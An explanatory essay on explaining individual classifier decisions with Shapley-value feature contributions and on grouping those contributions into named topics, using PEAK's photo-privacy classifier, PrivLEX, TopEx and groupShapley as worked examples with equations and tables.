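# Explaining a classifier's decision by named topics: dominant, supporting and opposing influences

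## What is a feature's contribution to a single decision?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. It takes inputs called features, such as the words of an email, a loan applicant's income or the tags on a photograph, and computes a score or probability for each class. A cut-off turns that number into a decision: spam or not spam, loan granted or refused. Explanations of a single decision often list each feature's contribution, a signed number showing how far and in which direction the feature moved the output. When there are many features, a further step can group the contributions under named topics and summarise them in a sentence, which can be no better than the contributions it summarises. *PEAK* (Ayci, Özgür and colleagues, 2023) describes an assistant of the same name that labels photos private or public and then tells the user, for instance, that a photo is private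 because it relates to the topic Child.

Explaining one decision differs from describing the whole model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a network that predicts outcomes for patients in critical care. A global method gives a predictor such as age one constant importance score, while a local method gives age a separate score for each patient. Global and local scores can differ greatly, since a model may rely on blood pressure across a population but hardly use it for a patient whose reading is ordinary. PEAK uses local contributions.

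Feature contributions are measured from a baseline, usually the model's average output. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) gives the example of a model that estimates the probability that person A will crash his car. The contributions add up to the difference between A's probability and the average for everyone with a driving licence, so they don't explain the whole of A's risk. If A's probability equals the average, they sum to zero, even if that average is high.

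### The easy case: models that add

In a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, the split is simple. A feature's contribution is its weight times the distance between its value and its average:

$$\text{contribution} = \text{weight} \times (\text{value} - \text{average value})$$

Suppose a lender's score starts at 10, adds 2 points for every thousand of income and subtracts 5 for every missed payment. The average applicant earns 40 thousand and has missed one payment, so the baseline is 10 + 80 − 5 = 85. An applicant who earns 50 thousand and has missed four payments scores 10 + 100 − 20 = 90. Relative to the average applicant, income contributes 2 × 10 = +20 and missed payments contribute −5 × 3 = −15. Adding these to the baseline gives the applicant's score, 85 + 20 − 15 = 90.

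A feature with a large weight therefore contributes nothing when its value is average. A feature can also contribute by being absent. For example, an applicant gains 5 points for having no missed payments. Ayci and colleagues saw the same effect with photographs when designing PEAK. A topic unrelated to a photo can receive a large negative value because the model uses the topic's absence as evidence. The researchers doubted that users needed to see this.

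Some classifiers that are not linear in their inputs are still additive on another scale. Naive Bayes treats the features as independent of one another within each class, so each feature adds its own term to the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of a class and that of its alternative). *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (Lemaire and Clérot, 2026) shows that with two classes, a feature's contribution is this term minus its average over the population, the same rule as for a linear model. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) opens with a naive Bayes model's prediction for a passenger on the Titanic. The prior chance of survival is 32%, and the model gives this passenger 67%. Being female is the only feature that raises the passenger's predicted chance of survival. Travelling third class lowers it,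 and being an adult lowers it slightly.

### Where interactions spoil the split

Most classifiers do not add up features' effects like this, because the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others. Štrumbelj and Kononenko give a simple example. A classifier outputs 1 if at least one of two features equals 1, and here both do. If we hide the first feature, the output is still certain to be 1, so that feature seems to make no difference. The same is true of the second. Changing one feature at a time therefore gives each feature zero contribution, although together they are the entire reason for the output.

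Their remedy is to begin with every feature hidden and reveal them one at a time. If each hidden value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the baseline chance of an output of 1 is 3/4. Revealing the first feature makes that output certain, a gain of 1/4, and revealing the second then adds nothing. In the opposite order, the second feature adds 1/4 and the first adds nothing. There is no reason to prefer either order, so each feature's contribution is the average of its two gains, 1/8. The baseline and the two contributions sum to the final output, 3/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.

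A feature's contribution depends on the assumption about the hidden values. For the same classifier and the same case, if each feature were 1 in nine cases out of ten, independently of the other, the baseline would be 0.99 and each contribution would shrink to 0.005.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives a second, more complex example. A sickness score is 5 when a patient has only one of fever and cough, 2 when the patient has both, and 0 when the patient has neither. For a patient with both symptoms, we start from a baseline of no symptoms.

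| Order | Fever's step | Cough's step |
|---|---|---|
| Fever first | 0 to 5: +5 | 5 to 2: −3 |
| Cough first | 5 to 2: −3 | 0 to 5: +5 |
| Average | +1 | +1 |

The contributions are +1 each and add up to the score of 2. When Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people online to divide the score in this case, the most common answer was much closer to these values than to those of rival methods.

However, the averages hide how much a feature's effect varies, which matters when we later describe features as supporting or opposing a decision. Both symptoms have a small positive contribution, yet each lowers the score by 3 when the other is already present. A contribution of +1 can come from a feature that always adds 1, or from one that adds 5 in some cases and subtracts 3 in others.

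### The general formula

With any number of features the aim is an additive account of the output. Write $f(x)$ for the model's output on case $x$, $\phi_0$ for the baseline and $\phi_i$ for the contribution of feature $i$ out of $M$ features:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_M$$

Let $v(S)$ stand for the output one would expect when only the features in the set $S$ are known. Then

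$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_{R}\big[\,v(\text{features before } i \text{ in } R, \text{ plus } i) - v(\text{features before } i \text{ in } R)\,\big]$$

where $R$ runs over all $M!$ orders in which the features could appear. This is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the features are the players, and the winnings are the distance between the prediction and the baseline.

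Many orders put the same set of features ahead of $i$, so one can sum over sets instead of orders and weight each set $S$ by $|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!/M!$. With three features, the step for $i$ gets weight 1/3 when $i$ comes first, 1/3 when it comes last, and 1/6 when it comes after each of the other two features alone.

Lundberg and Lee named this application of Shapley values to a model's predictions SHAP. Their case for it rests on three properties that, among additive methods, only Shapley values have together. Local accuracy means that the baseline and the contributions add up exactly to the output. Missingness means that a feature gets zero if revealing it never changes the expected output. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every situation, the feature's contribution does not fall.

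A plausible method can violate consistency. A decision tree makes its prediction by testing a series of features. The Saabas method, an older shortcut, follows a case's path down the tree and credits each change in the expected output to the feature tested at that step. This amounts to using a single order. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) found in *Explainable AI for Trees* that a feature's Saabas value can go down when the model is changed to depend on it more. In a tree that outputs 1 only if several conditions all hold, the features tested near the top get much less credit than those near the bottom, although every condition is equally necessary.

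The uniqueness result holds only once $v$ has been chosen. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every method they cover relies on assumptions, and they regard $v$ as often the most consequential choice in a Shapley calculation. The three properties also do not guarantee that a contribution reflects anything outside the model. Haufe and colleagues report that Shapley values can assign contributions to features that have no statistical association with the outcome.

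### What it means for a feature to be unknown

A classifier normally needs a value for every feature. To work out $v(S)$, a method therefore fills in the unknown features with many values drawn from data and averages the classifier's outputs. Independent averaging, also called interventional, draws these values from the whole population, whatever the known features are. Conditional averaging, also called observational, draws them only from cases that match the known features. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two agree only when the features are independent of one another.

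Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give the example of a model that outputs its first feature and ignores its second. In the data, the two features are always equal, and are 0 or 1 with equal chance. When both are 1 and the baseline is 1/2, the first feature contributes 1/2 and the second 0 under independent averaging. Conditional averaging splits the contribution equally, 1/4 each, because the second feature's value reveals the first's, even though the model never uses the second.

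Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by conditional averaging but used independent averaging as an approximation, since conditional averages are hard to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that independent averaging is the right definition, because asking what made the model produce an output means asking what would happen if its inputs changed, and changing one input to a program doesn't change the others. Aas and colleagues instead treat the conditional version as the target. They warn that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model, and they developed better estimates of the conditional averages. Another drawback of independent averaging is that it runs the model on combinations of features that could never occur together.

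Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the choice between independent and conditional rankings depends on the use. They trained a model of loan default, ranked each applicant's features by contribution, and set the features to their averages one at a time, starting from the top of the ranking. The predicted risk fell much further with the independent ranking, as one would expect if that ranking identifies the features the model actually uses. In a second experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40, because it spreads credit to genes that carry the same information. For the same reason, body mass index received some of the credit in a model of mortality that did not include it.

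The independent version seems better for telling someone why a classifier decided as it did, and Chen and colleagues say the same about most uses of this kind. The choice matters for photographs, where tags such as "baby" and "child" often turn up together. With conditional averaging, a tag that the classifier ignores could appear among the reasons.

### Probability or log-odds

A feature's contribution can also depend on whether a method splits the classifier's output as a probability or as log-odds, because the conversion between the two is nonlinear. Increasing the log-odds from 0 to 2 raises the probability from 50% to 88%, while increasing them from 2 to 4 raises it only from 88% to 98%.

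*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) compares contributions to the log-odds with contributions to the probability, for models whose log-odds are a weighted sum of two independent features. In some cases the two sets of contributions differ in the sign they give a feature, and in others they differ in which feature matters most. In one case, both features are exactly at their averages. Both contributions to the log-odds are then zero, because the formula is linear, but if the average case already leans towards the class, both contributions to the probability are positive. This happens because variation around the average pulls the mean probability below the probability of the average case. Learning that a feature is at its average removes some of that variation and so raises the expected probability. Kumar and Chandran also calculate contributions to the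 yes-or-no decision. These jump at the cut-off, so two nearly identical applicants on either side of it can get very different explanations. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) also shows that the ranking of one model's most important features changes between log-odds and probability.

Users seldom choose the units deliberately. According to its documentation, the SHAP software library by default reports contributions in log-odds for classifiers built with XGBoost, a popular tree package, and in probabilities for random forests from the scikit-learn library. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees. PEAK uses a random forest, so its contributions are presumably changes in probability.

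### From sampling to exact values

Štrumbelj and Kononenko turned Shapley's formula into a practical method for explaining any classifier's individual decisions. Their earlier version retrained the classifier for every subset of features. The 2010 method needs no retraining. It draws random feature orders and random cases, then averages the resulting changes in the prediction. They estimate that, in the worst case, about 65,000 draws per feature bring 99% of the contributions within 0.01 of the true value. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing explanation methods share the additive form, including LIME, which fits a small linear model around the case being explained. They also proposed Kernel SHAP, which estimates all the contributions together by regression and needs fewer runs of the model.

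Sampling still gets slow as the number of features grows. On a heart arrhythmia dataset with 279 features, Štrumbelj and Kononenko needed more than an hour to explain a single prediction from one of their models. Brute-force exact calculation is infeasible at that size because the number of subsets doubles with every added feature.

TreeExplainer, the method of Lundberg and colleagues, avoids this problem for models made of decision trees. To find the expected output when only some features are known, it walks down each tree. If a split tests a known feature, it takes the branch that the case would take, and if the feature is unknown, it takes both branches and weights them by how many training cases went each way. Repeating this for every subset of features would take time exponential in the number of features, so the algorithm handles all subsets in one pass, tracking what proportion of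 the subsets of each size reaches each leaf. The running time then grows with the number of trees, their leaves and the square of their depth. The values are exact for this way of filling in the unknown features, which Aas and colleagues describe as capturing some but not all of the dependence between features.

The SHAP library now uses independent averaging when the user supplies a background dataset, and the training counts in the tree otherwise. Two analysts explaining the same forest can therefore get different contributions if only one of them supplies a background dataset.

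PEAK applies TreeExplainer to a random forest whose features are 20 topics. Lundberg and colleagues explain models with far more features, including a kidney disease model with 333 and a model of hospital procedures with 2,185. Each patient or procedure then gets that many signed numbers, most of which have no obvious place in a sentence. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already called a comprehensible explanation with a hundred or more features "a problem in its own right", and they dropped every contribution of 0.01 or less from one of their charts to keep it readable. Ayci and colleagues write that even with topics, showing users every value would be "cumbersome and confusing" as the number of topics grows.

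## How are features grouped into topics, and who names them?

To shorten a long list of contributions, someone has to decide which features belong together and what to call each group. Researchers have used four sources for these groups. A program can learn them from data by finding features that often occur together. They can also come from a published word list, or from a vocabulary written for another purpose, such as data-protection law. Finally, an analyst can set them by hand, grouping features that are of the same type or statistically dependent.

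The methods also differ in when they group features. PEAK groups its tags first and trains its classifier on the groups, so poor topics make the classifier less accurate. Other methods group the contributions of the features afterwards, without changing the classifier, so poor topics can worsen the explanation but not the classifier's accuracy.

### PEAK's topics, step by step

Ayci and colleagues started with 32,000 photos from PicAlert, a collection of Flickr images that 81 annotators had labelled private or public. They counted a photo as private if at least one annotator called it private, and as public only if every annotator called it public. They used 27,000 photos for training and kept 5,000 for testing.

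Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service, then gave each photo 20 tags in plain words such as "tree" or "baby". The choice of tagger greatly affected accuracy. In *Towards Trustworthy Personal Assistants for Privacy*, the doctoral thesis behind PEAK, Aycı (2023) trained a random forest on tags from five sources, using about 7,000 photos with unanimous labels. Clarifai's tags gave 86% accuracy, compared with 65% to 69% for tags from four standard image-recognition networks. The networks also produced tags such as "pjs" that may mean nothing to a reader.

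The next step turns the tags into a table $X$, with a row for each photo and a column for each distinct tag. Each cell holds a TF-IDF weight (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which is high when a tag is frequent in that photo's list but rare in the collection. Since a tag appears only once in a photo's list, the weight mostly reflects rarity, so a common tag like "people" counts for less than an unusual one.

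PEAK finds its topics in this table by non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the table by the product of two smaller ones:

$$X \approx W H$$

$W$ has a row for each photo and a column for each topic, and each entry measures how strongly the photo belongs to the topic. $H$ has a row for each topic and a column for each tag, and each entry measures how strongly the tag belongs to the topic. The algorithm fills both with random numbers and then adjusts them repeatedly to reduce $\|X - WH\|_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared errors. No entry may be negative, so the approximation can only add topics together to describe a photo, which makes the topics easier to interpret.

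For example, suppose one topic gives "child" a weight of 0.8 and "baby" 0.6, while another gives "tree" 0.9. If a photo's row in $W$ is (0.5, 0.1), its approximate tag weights are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for "child", 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for "baby" and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for "tree". The photo's real tag list may contain "baby" but not "child", which would make the approximation wrong for this photo. Grouping the two tags still reduces the total error if they occur together in many other photos.

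The factorisation doesn't use the private and public labels, so the topics reflect which tags occur together and may have nothing to do with privacy. A random forest then learns to predict the labels from the photos' topic scores. It classified 88% of the test photos correctly. Some topics lean towards one class, People towards private and Sky towards public, but none belongs exclusively to either.

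### Why 20 topics?

The algorithm does not determine the number of topics, so Ayci and colleagues compared 10 with 20 by measuring coherence. In a coherent topic, the tags are similar to each other and different from those of other topics. They represented each tag by its word2vec vector, a list of 300 numbers learned from news text. Words with similar uses have similar vectors, so they measured the similarities between the top tags and averaged them.

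| | 10 topics | 20 topics |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity within topics (higher is better) | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Similarity between topics (lower is better) | 0.48 | 0.43 |

The researchers chose 20 topics because that setting did better on both measures. This is thin evidence, since they report only one figure for each of two settings. Using 15 or 40 topics might have done better still, and a different random start might have reversed a gap of 0.02. They also don't report asking people to judge which set of topics made more sense.

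The figures are also strange because, with either number of topics, the similarity between topics is more than twice the similarity within them. Taken literally, this means that a tag resembles the tags of other topics more than those of its own. Perhaps the two figures were calculated differently, such as by comparing pairs of tags within topics but averaged vectors between them, but the paper gives no formula to confirm this. We can use the figures to rank 20 topics above 10, but not to show that the 20 are coherent.

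More topics can also split what a viewer would regard as one reason. *Explain to Me* (Ayci, Özgür and colleagues, 2023), a two-page account of the same approach, shows a public photo whose explanation lists Garden, Nature and Snow as three topics. When a theme is divided among more topics, any single topic is less likely to look decisive.

The factorisation gives each topic a row of weights but no name. Ayci and colleagues named all 20 topics by hand. They called one topic Nature because its top tags were "tree", "park", "wood", "nature" and "outdoors", and another Child because its top three were "child", "baby" and "fun". They don't report whether other people would have picked the same names. PEAK shows each topic's name alongside the tags that the photo shares with that topic, so a user can see some of what the name stands for.

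### Learning topics from captions

Because PEAK builds its topics from tags alone, wrong tags can distort them. *Image-guided topic modeling for interpretable privacy classification* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2024) tries to prevent this by using the images as well. Its classifier, Priv×ITM, first groups photos that look alike into clusters. A vision-language model then writes a description of each photo, about 100 words long on average, and a language model extracts keywords from it. An object detector removes keywords for things it doesn't detect in the photo. A topic model, run separately inside each cluster, picks out the typical words. The ten words that best match the cluster's average image become its "descriptor", which serves as a topic.

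Each filter catches errors that the others miss. In one cluster of 69 intimate photos, 12 had the keyword "cup", although none contained a cup. The object detector caught only five of the 12 errors, but the comparison with the cluster's average image kept "cup" out of the descriptor.

Baia and Cavallaro also ran the topic model on all the photos' tags at once, as PEAK does with its factorisation. With a minimum topic size of 30 photos, average accuracy over 30 random starts was 81.7%, compared with 86.0% when they clustered the images first, and the results varied about four times as much from run to run. With a minimum size of ten, the two approaches differed very little. Their topic model differs from PEAK's, but the result suggests that topics learned from tags can depend heavily on the random start and the minimum topic size.

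### Word lists

*TopEx* (Havaldar, Stein and colleagues, 2023) applies topics after the classifier has made its predictions. It compares two language models trained for the same task, such as predicting the star rating of a Yelp review. Tens of thousands of words have too many Shapley values to compare by eye, so TopEx adds up the values of the words under each topic. The topics can come from a topic model or a ready-made lexicon.

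For the learned version, the researchers used latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of probabilities over words. They left out the 100 most frequent words in each dataset and set the number of topics to 30. They named each topic by reading its top 15 to 20 words. They report that every topic had a unifying theme and was easy to name, but their results list one topic as "xbubzx". It was among the topics on which the two models differed most in a task about bloggers.

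The ready-made lexicon was LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), which lists words under categories such as positive emotion, anxiety and the pronoun "we". Its categories are already named and stay the same across datasets, which is convenient for comparing models. The list doesn't cover every word, so Havaldar and colleagues put the rest in a separate topic.

A word can also belong to several categories, and TopEx then divides its weight equally among them. This can make one influence look like several. When one of the models predicted fear, the three most important LIWC categories were emotion in general, negative emotion and anxiety, which describe the same reaction at three levels of detail.

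### Groups based on type or dependence

Tables of customer or patient data rarely need a topic model, because people already know what the columns mean. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) proposes two ways to group such features, both of which put each feature in exactly one group.

Their first strategy is to group features by type. In a model of house prices, the distances to the nearest shop, gym and public transport could form a group called locality, and a hot tub and a wine cellar a group called luxury amenities. For a car-insurance model, the researchers sorted the features into Personal Information, Track Record and Car Information. The names are easy to choose but can be very broad. Personal Information covers 13 features, from the driver's income and education to the distance to work. For a single mother of four who drives 27 miles to work, this group raises the predicted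 chance of a claim more than the others do. Jullum and colleagues point to her long commute and her two children who drive, but she could not learn this from the group's name alone.

The other strategy is to group features that depend on each other, for instance by clustering them by their correlations. Conditional averaging spreads credit among these features, and grouping them combines it, so their joint effect becomes visible again. The groups may be hard to name, though, because correlated features don't always share a subject. For example, an analyst might have to invent a name for a cluster containing income, education and home value.

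Jullum and colleagues write that there is "no gold standard" for grouping features, and that it may help to explain the same prediction with several groupings. If the topic that seems to matter most changes with the grouping, readers should know that before relying on any of the groupings.

### Vocabularies from outside the data

In *PrivLEX*, Baranouskaya and Cavallaro (2026) took their topics from the Data Privacy Vocabulary, a public list of types of personal data based on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, Data Governance Act and AI Act. The list has four levels of detail. They mostly used terms from the third level and moved the finest terms into the descriptions of broader terms as examples, so browser history became an example of browsing behaviour. This left 131 concepts, each with a name and a short description.

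PrivLEX uses CLIP to find these concepts in a photo. CLIP is a model that turns images and text into vectors and places matching pairs close together. A concept's score is the cosine similarity between the photo's vector and the vector of the concept's name and description. A logistic regression, a linear classifier, then uses the scores to predict whether the photo is private or public. The training photos don't need to be labeled with the concepts they contain. A classifier that scores named concepts and decides from those scores alone is called a concept bottleneck model.

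Using an outside vocabulary does not necessarily group features into topics. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) describes ConceptX, which uses ConceptNet, a graph of more than 8 million nodes, to choose which words of a prompt to explain. ConceptX favours words with many links in the graph, but each "concept" is still a single word.

A language model can also write the vocabulary. In *PriCBMs*, Pei, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o for candidate concepts for each privacy category. They ranked each candidate by its similarity to its own category minus its similarity to the closest other category, which favours concepts that separate one category from the rest. They then clustered the best candidates and kept one from each cluster to avoid near-duplicates. They made no concepts for safe photos, because the contents of a safe photo can also appear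 in a private one. A photo counts as safe only if the classifier finds none of the private categories.

Concept lists generated by a language model can have serious gaps. Baia and Cavallaro asked ChatGPT for concepts that make a photo private, and its list left out nudity and political preferences. A classifier using this list found 49% of the private photos in PrivacyAlert, a set of 6,800 Flickr images. Rewording the list by hand lowered the figure to 39%. It rose to 71% when the researchers also added the missing concepts, an increase they attribute mainly to the concept of nudity.

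### What a vocabulary costs in accuracy

A classifier that uses only named topics to classify a photo loses any information the topics leave out. In their paper on PrivLEX, Baranouskaya and Cavallaro compared several such classifiers on the PrivacyAlert dataset. Only about a quarter of its photos are private, so a program that labeled every photo "public" would be right about 75% of the time. They therefore relied mainly on balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage of private photos and the percentage of public photos classified correctly, and would give that program a score of 50%.

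| Classifier | Source of its topics | Balanced accuracy (%) | Plain accuracy (%) | Private photos found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEAK | Learned from tags | 76.56 | 84.61 | 60.44 |
| 8PS | Eight features chosen by people | 80.44 | 80.67 | 80.00 |
| Priv×ITM | Learned from captions | 82.19 | 86.94 | 72.67 |
| PrivLEX | Legal vocabulary | 83.21 | 87.05 | 75.53 |
| SVM×IB | None | 83.19 | 89.11 | 73.33 |

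SVM×IB, which works directly on image vectors and has no named topics, has the highest balanced accuracy of the uninterpretable models in the comparison. PrivLEX matches its balanced accuracy but is two points behind on plain accuracy. PEAK's balanced accuracy is almost seven points lower, mainly because it misses private photos. It found 90% of private photos in its own test set but only 60% here. The two sets are not directly comparable, since PEAK's was balanced between the classes and counted a photo as private if a single annotator did.

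As few as eight features can give higher balanced accuracy than PEAK's topics. *Human-interpretable and deep features for image privacy classification* (2023) derives the 8PS features from an analysis of how people label photos. The features cover people in the photo and violent, medical or sexual content. Classification with these features identifies more of the private photos than any other method in the table, but also produces more false alarms.

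The published margins also depend on who ran PEAK. Baia and Cavallaro had earlier tested it on the same dataset using their own tags and got a plain accuracy of 81.2%, versus 84.6% in the later comparison. They reported a lead of more than five points over PEAK in plain accuracy, although they call it "unweighted binary accuracy". In the later comparison, their lead is 2.3 points in plain accuracy and 5.6 points in balanced accuracy.

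None of this isolates the effect of the topics, because the methods also use different image models and classifiers. A second experiment with PrivLEX comes closer, because Baranouskaya and Cavallaro changed only the list of concepts and kept the rest of the system fixed. On PrivacyAlert, balanced accuracy was 83.2% with the 131 legal concepts, 83.4% with 124 concepts written by GPT-4o, and 83.0% with an older list of 67 privacy attributes. It was lower with two shorter lists, one of 14 broad categories (80.4%) and one of 36 concepts without descriptions (78.0%). On VISPR, a set of about 22,000 photos annotated with those 67 attributes, the two shorter lists scored about ten points lower than the legal list.

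The classifier was no more accurate with the legal concepts than with a list a language model could write. Accuracy seems to depend on having enough specific concepts, with descriptions. The argument for using legal terms is that they have public definitions, which people can look up and dispute.

Using topics can reduce performance more in other fields. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) tests models that judge pain from sheep's faces. Making the models base their decisions on only eight named facial signs lowered agreement with the correct labels from 0.609 to 0.524, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Eight numbers may be too few to hold all the information the model could use.

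### Which tags carry the signal

The topics can contain only what the tags capture, so it matters which kinds of tag are useful. Baranouskaya and Cavallaro (2025), in *The Impact of Abstract and Object Tags on Image Privacy Classification*, compared tags that name objects with more abstract ones. They sorted Clarifai's tags using published ratings of how concrete each word is, from 1 to 5. Words rated at least 4.75, such as "skin", counted as objects, and the rest counted as abstract, including "spirituality" at 1.07 but also "kiss" at 4.48. To make the comparison fair, they kept the 1,000 most informative tags of each kind and gave every photo the same number of tags.

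On PrivacyAlert, with up to five tags per photo, abstract tags beat object tags by about four points on average in macro F1, a score that gives both classes equal weight. A classifier with five abstract tags did as well as one with 11 object tags. The advantage faded as the number of tags grew, and by 13 tags per photo the kind of tag hardly mattered on any of the three datasets. On VISPR, where annotators mark specific attributes instead of giving a personal judgement, the kind of tag made little difference even with few tags.

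PEAK uses 20 tags per photo, so its classifier probably loses little accuracy if most of them name objects. But its explanations show only a few tags. Someone who reads "man", "room" and "skin" may not see why a photo is private, even if the classifier could classify it correctly from the full list.

### When the name does not fit

A topic's name can suggest something other than what the classifier has detected. PrivLEX sometimes treats "residency" as medical residency, though in the vocabulary it concerns where a person lives. It also matches "digital fingerprint", a way of tracking someone's device, to pictures of actual fingerprints. The legal names are correct, but CLIP interprets them without their legal context.

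Baranouskaya and Cavallaro measured how often such errors occur by testing CLIP on the VISPR attributes, which have human annotations. Balanced accuracy averaged about 72% across the attributes. CLIP recognised passports, signatures and physical disabilities well, but did worse on places of birth, hobbies and personal relationships, which can look like almost anything. With descriptions in the legal style, average precision was only 14%, so about six out of seven detections were wrong for a typical attribute. The thresholds favoured finding rare attributes over avoiding false alarms, so the same error rate may not apply to the concepts PrivLEX shows its users. Still, a classifier can correctly label an image as private or public and name the wrong reasons for it.

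A score can also carry information unrelated to its name. Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) call this leakage in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*. Early results showed that restricting a classifier to named concepts reduced gender bias only slightly. If a concept's score is slightly higher in pictures of women, the classifier can still use it to infer gender, and only the concept will appear in the explanation.

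Even an accurate name doesn't tell the reader which class a topic supports. In PEAK's examples, Child is evidence for private. Baia and Cavallaro found that annotators marked 28% of the photos in PrivacyAlert's cluster of children as private, compared with 97% in VISPR's. Child's contribution to a decision therefore depends on whose labels the classifier learned from.

Learned topics can miss a subject. Matrix factorisation reduces the total error over all photos, so a tag that appears in only a few has little influence on the topics, even though TF-IDF gives rare tags extra weight. A passport or a payment card may be the most private thing in a photo but too rare to get a topic. Clustering can also miss subjects. In PrivacyAlert, 31% of the photos Baia and Cavallaro tried to cluster did not fit in any cluster, so they did not influence the descriptors.

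A fixed vocabulary can include payment cards from the start, but the classifier must still learn from data how much they matter. Baranouskaya and Cavallaro warn that with so few examples, a few wrong labels or recognition errors can strongly affect the weight the classifier learns.

Researchers can test whether a group's name fits its members. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tested groups of components inside a language model. They had a second language model group the components using short descriptions. They then gave a language model a group's description and ten components, only one of which belonged to the group. It picked the right one 81% of the time for machine-made groups similar in size to the human ones, 67% for groups made by people and 22% for random groups. Because the judge was also a language model, the result doesn't show that people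 would find the machine's names clearer.

A name can also pass such a test without being informative enough. When Patel and colleagues applied the method to arithmetic problems, the labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier research had found. People could judge PEAK's names in a similar test, where they would see the word "Child" and have to pick out "fun" as one of its top three tags.

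## How do many contributions become one contribution for a topic?

To attribute a photo's "private" label to the topic Child, a program needs a single number for that topic. The designer can train the classifier on topics, so that each contribution belongs to a topic. If the classifier uses individual features, an analyst can either add up the contributions of a topic's features or treat the whole topic as one player in the Shapley calculation. These two methods can give different numbers for the same classifier and case.

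### Topics as the classifier's inputs

PEAK trains its classifier on topics, so Ayci and colleagues have no contributions left to combine.

The drawback is that PEAK doesn't calculate how much each tag contributed. It only shows which of a topic's tags the photo has. If a photo has the tags "child", "baby" and "fun", we can't tell from the contribution of Child whether "fun" mattered. A tag can also have some weight in several topics, so removing "baby" from a photo could change several topic scores. Some of that tag's influence would then appear under topics whose names don't suggest it.

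Trying a different grouping is also harder with this design because it means training a new classifier. If the explanation changes, the cause could be the new topics or the new classifier.

### Adding up the features' contributions

When the classifier uses individual features, the simplest method is to add up their Shapley values. For a topic $A$,

$$\phi_A^{\text{sum}} = \sum_{i \in A} \phi_i$$

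If every feature belongs to exactly one topic, adding up the feature contributions within each topic leaves the overall total unchanged. That total is the difference between the prediction and the baseline.

A word can belong to more than one topic, however. Havaldar and colleagues handle this in TopEx by dividing each word's contribution among its topics:

$$L_t = \sum_{w} P(t \mid w)\, l_w$$

Here $l_w$ is the signed contribution of word $w$ to the prediction for one text, and $P(t \mid w)$ is the probability that the word belongs to topic $t$. LDA, the topic model they use, gives the probability of each word given a topic. To reverse this, they assume that all topics are equally common and rescale each word's probabilities across topics to add up to 1. Suppose "tasty" has a probability of 0.006 in a topic called Food, 0.002 in one called Atmosphere and zero in the rest. Its weights are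 then 0.75 for Food and 0.25 for Atmosphere. If the word adds 0.8 to the score for a five-star review, Food gets 0.6 of this and Atmosphere 0.2. Because each word's weights add up to 1, the topics account for the whole prediction.

This division works only when contributions are added up. The Shapley calculation for whole topics needs every feature to be either known or unknown at each step, so a program can't use it to reveal three quarters of a word.

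For TopEx's main results, Havaldar and colleagues take absolute values before averaging. The method compares models over whole datasets, where a word may raise the score of one review and lower that of another. Keeping the signs would make such a word look unimportant.

For a single decision, topic scores that ignore the signs of the contributions generally don't add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. Suppose one topic has two features that contribute +0.5 and −0.2, and another has one that contributes +0.1. The signed sums are +0.3 and +0.1, and their total of +0.4 is exactly how far the prediction lies above the baseline. The sums of absolute values are 0.7 and 0.1, and their total of 0.8 is twice that distance and doesn't show its direction. The two totals have the same size only when all the contributions have the same sign. Havaldar and colleagues therefore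 give the signed formula above for single texts, and take absolute values only when they combine the topic scores of many texts.

### Treating a topic as one player

The alternative is to apply Shapley's formula to topics instead of features. Jullum and colleagues define the group Shapley value of topic $A$ as

$$\phi_A^{\text{group}} = \sum_{T} \frac{|T|!\,(G-|T|-1)!}{G!}\,\big[v(T \cup A) - v(T)\big]$$

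where $G$ is the number of topics, $T$ runs over all sets of the other topics, and $|T|$ counts the topics in the set. As before, $v$ is the expected output when only some features are known. The only change is that all the features of a topic become known at the same moment. These values also add up to the distance between the prediction and the baseline.

Treating topics as players greatly reduces computation. The exact formula for one feature's contribution has $2^{M-1}$ terms when there are $M$ features, while the formula for one topic's contribution has $2^{G-1}$ terms when there are $G$ topics. Jullum and colleagues calculate that grouping 50 features into five topics reduces the computation by a factor of more than $10^{13}$. *shapr* (2025) describes an R and Python package that calculates group contributions from a named list of the features in each group.

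The two methods can give very different results. Suppose a classifier has five binary features and outputs 1 if all five are present and 0 otherwise. We explain a case with all five features against a baseline with none. Topic A contains four of the features and topic B contains the fifth.

| Method | Topic A | Topic B |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the features' Shapley values | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Treat each topic as one player | 0.5 | 0.5 |

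The output changes from 0 to 1 only when the last feature is added. Each of the five features comes last in a fifth of the orders, so each contributes 0.2, and topic A's four features together contribute 0.8. If the topics are the players instead, there are only two orders, A before B and B before A. The second topic completes the set in each order, so each topic contributes 0.5.

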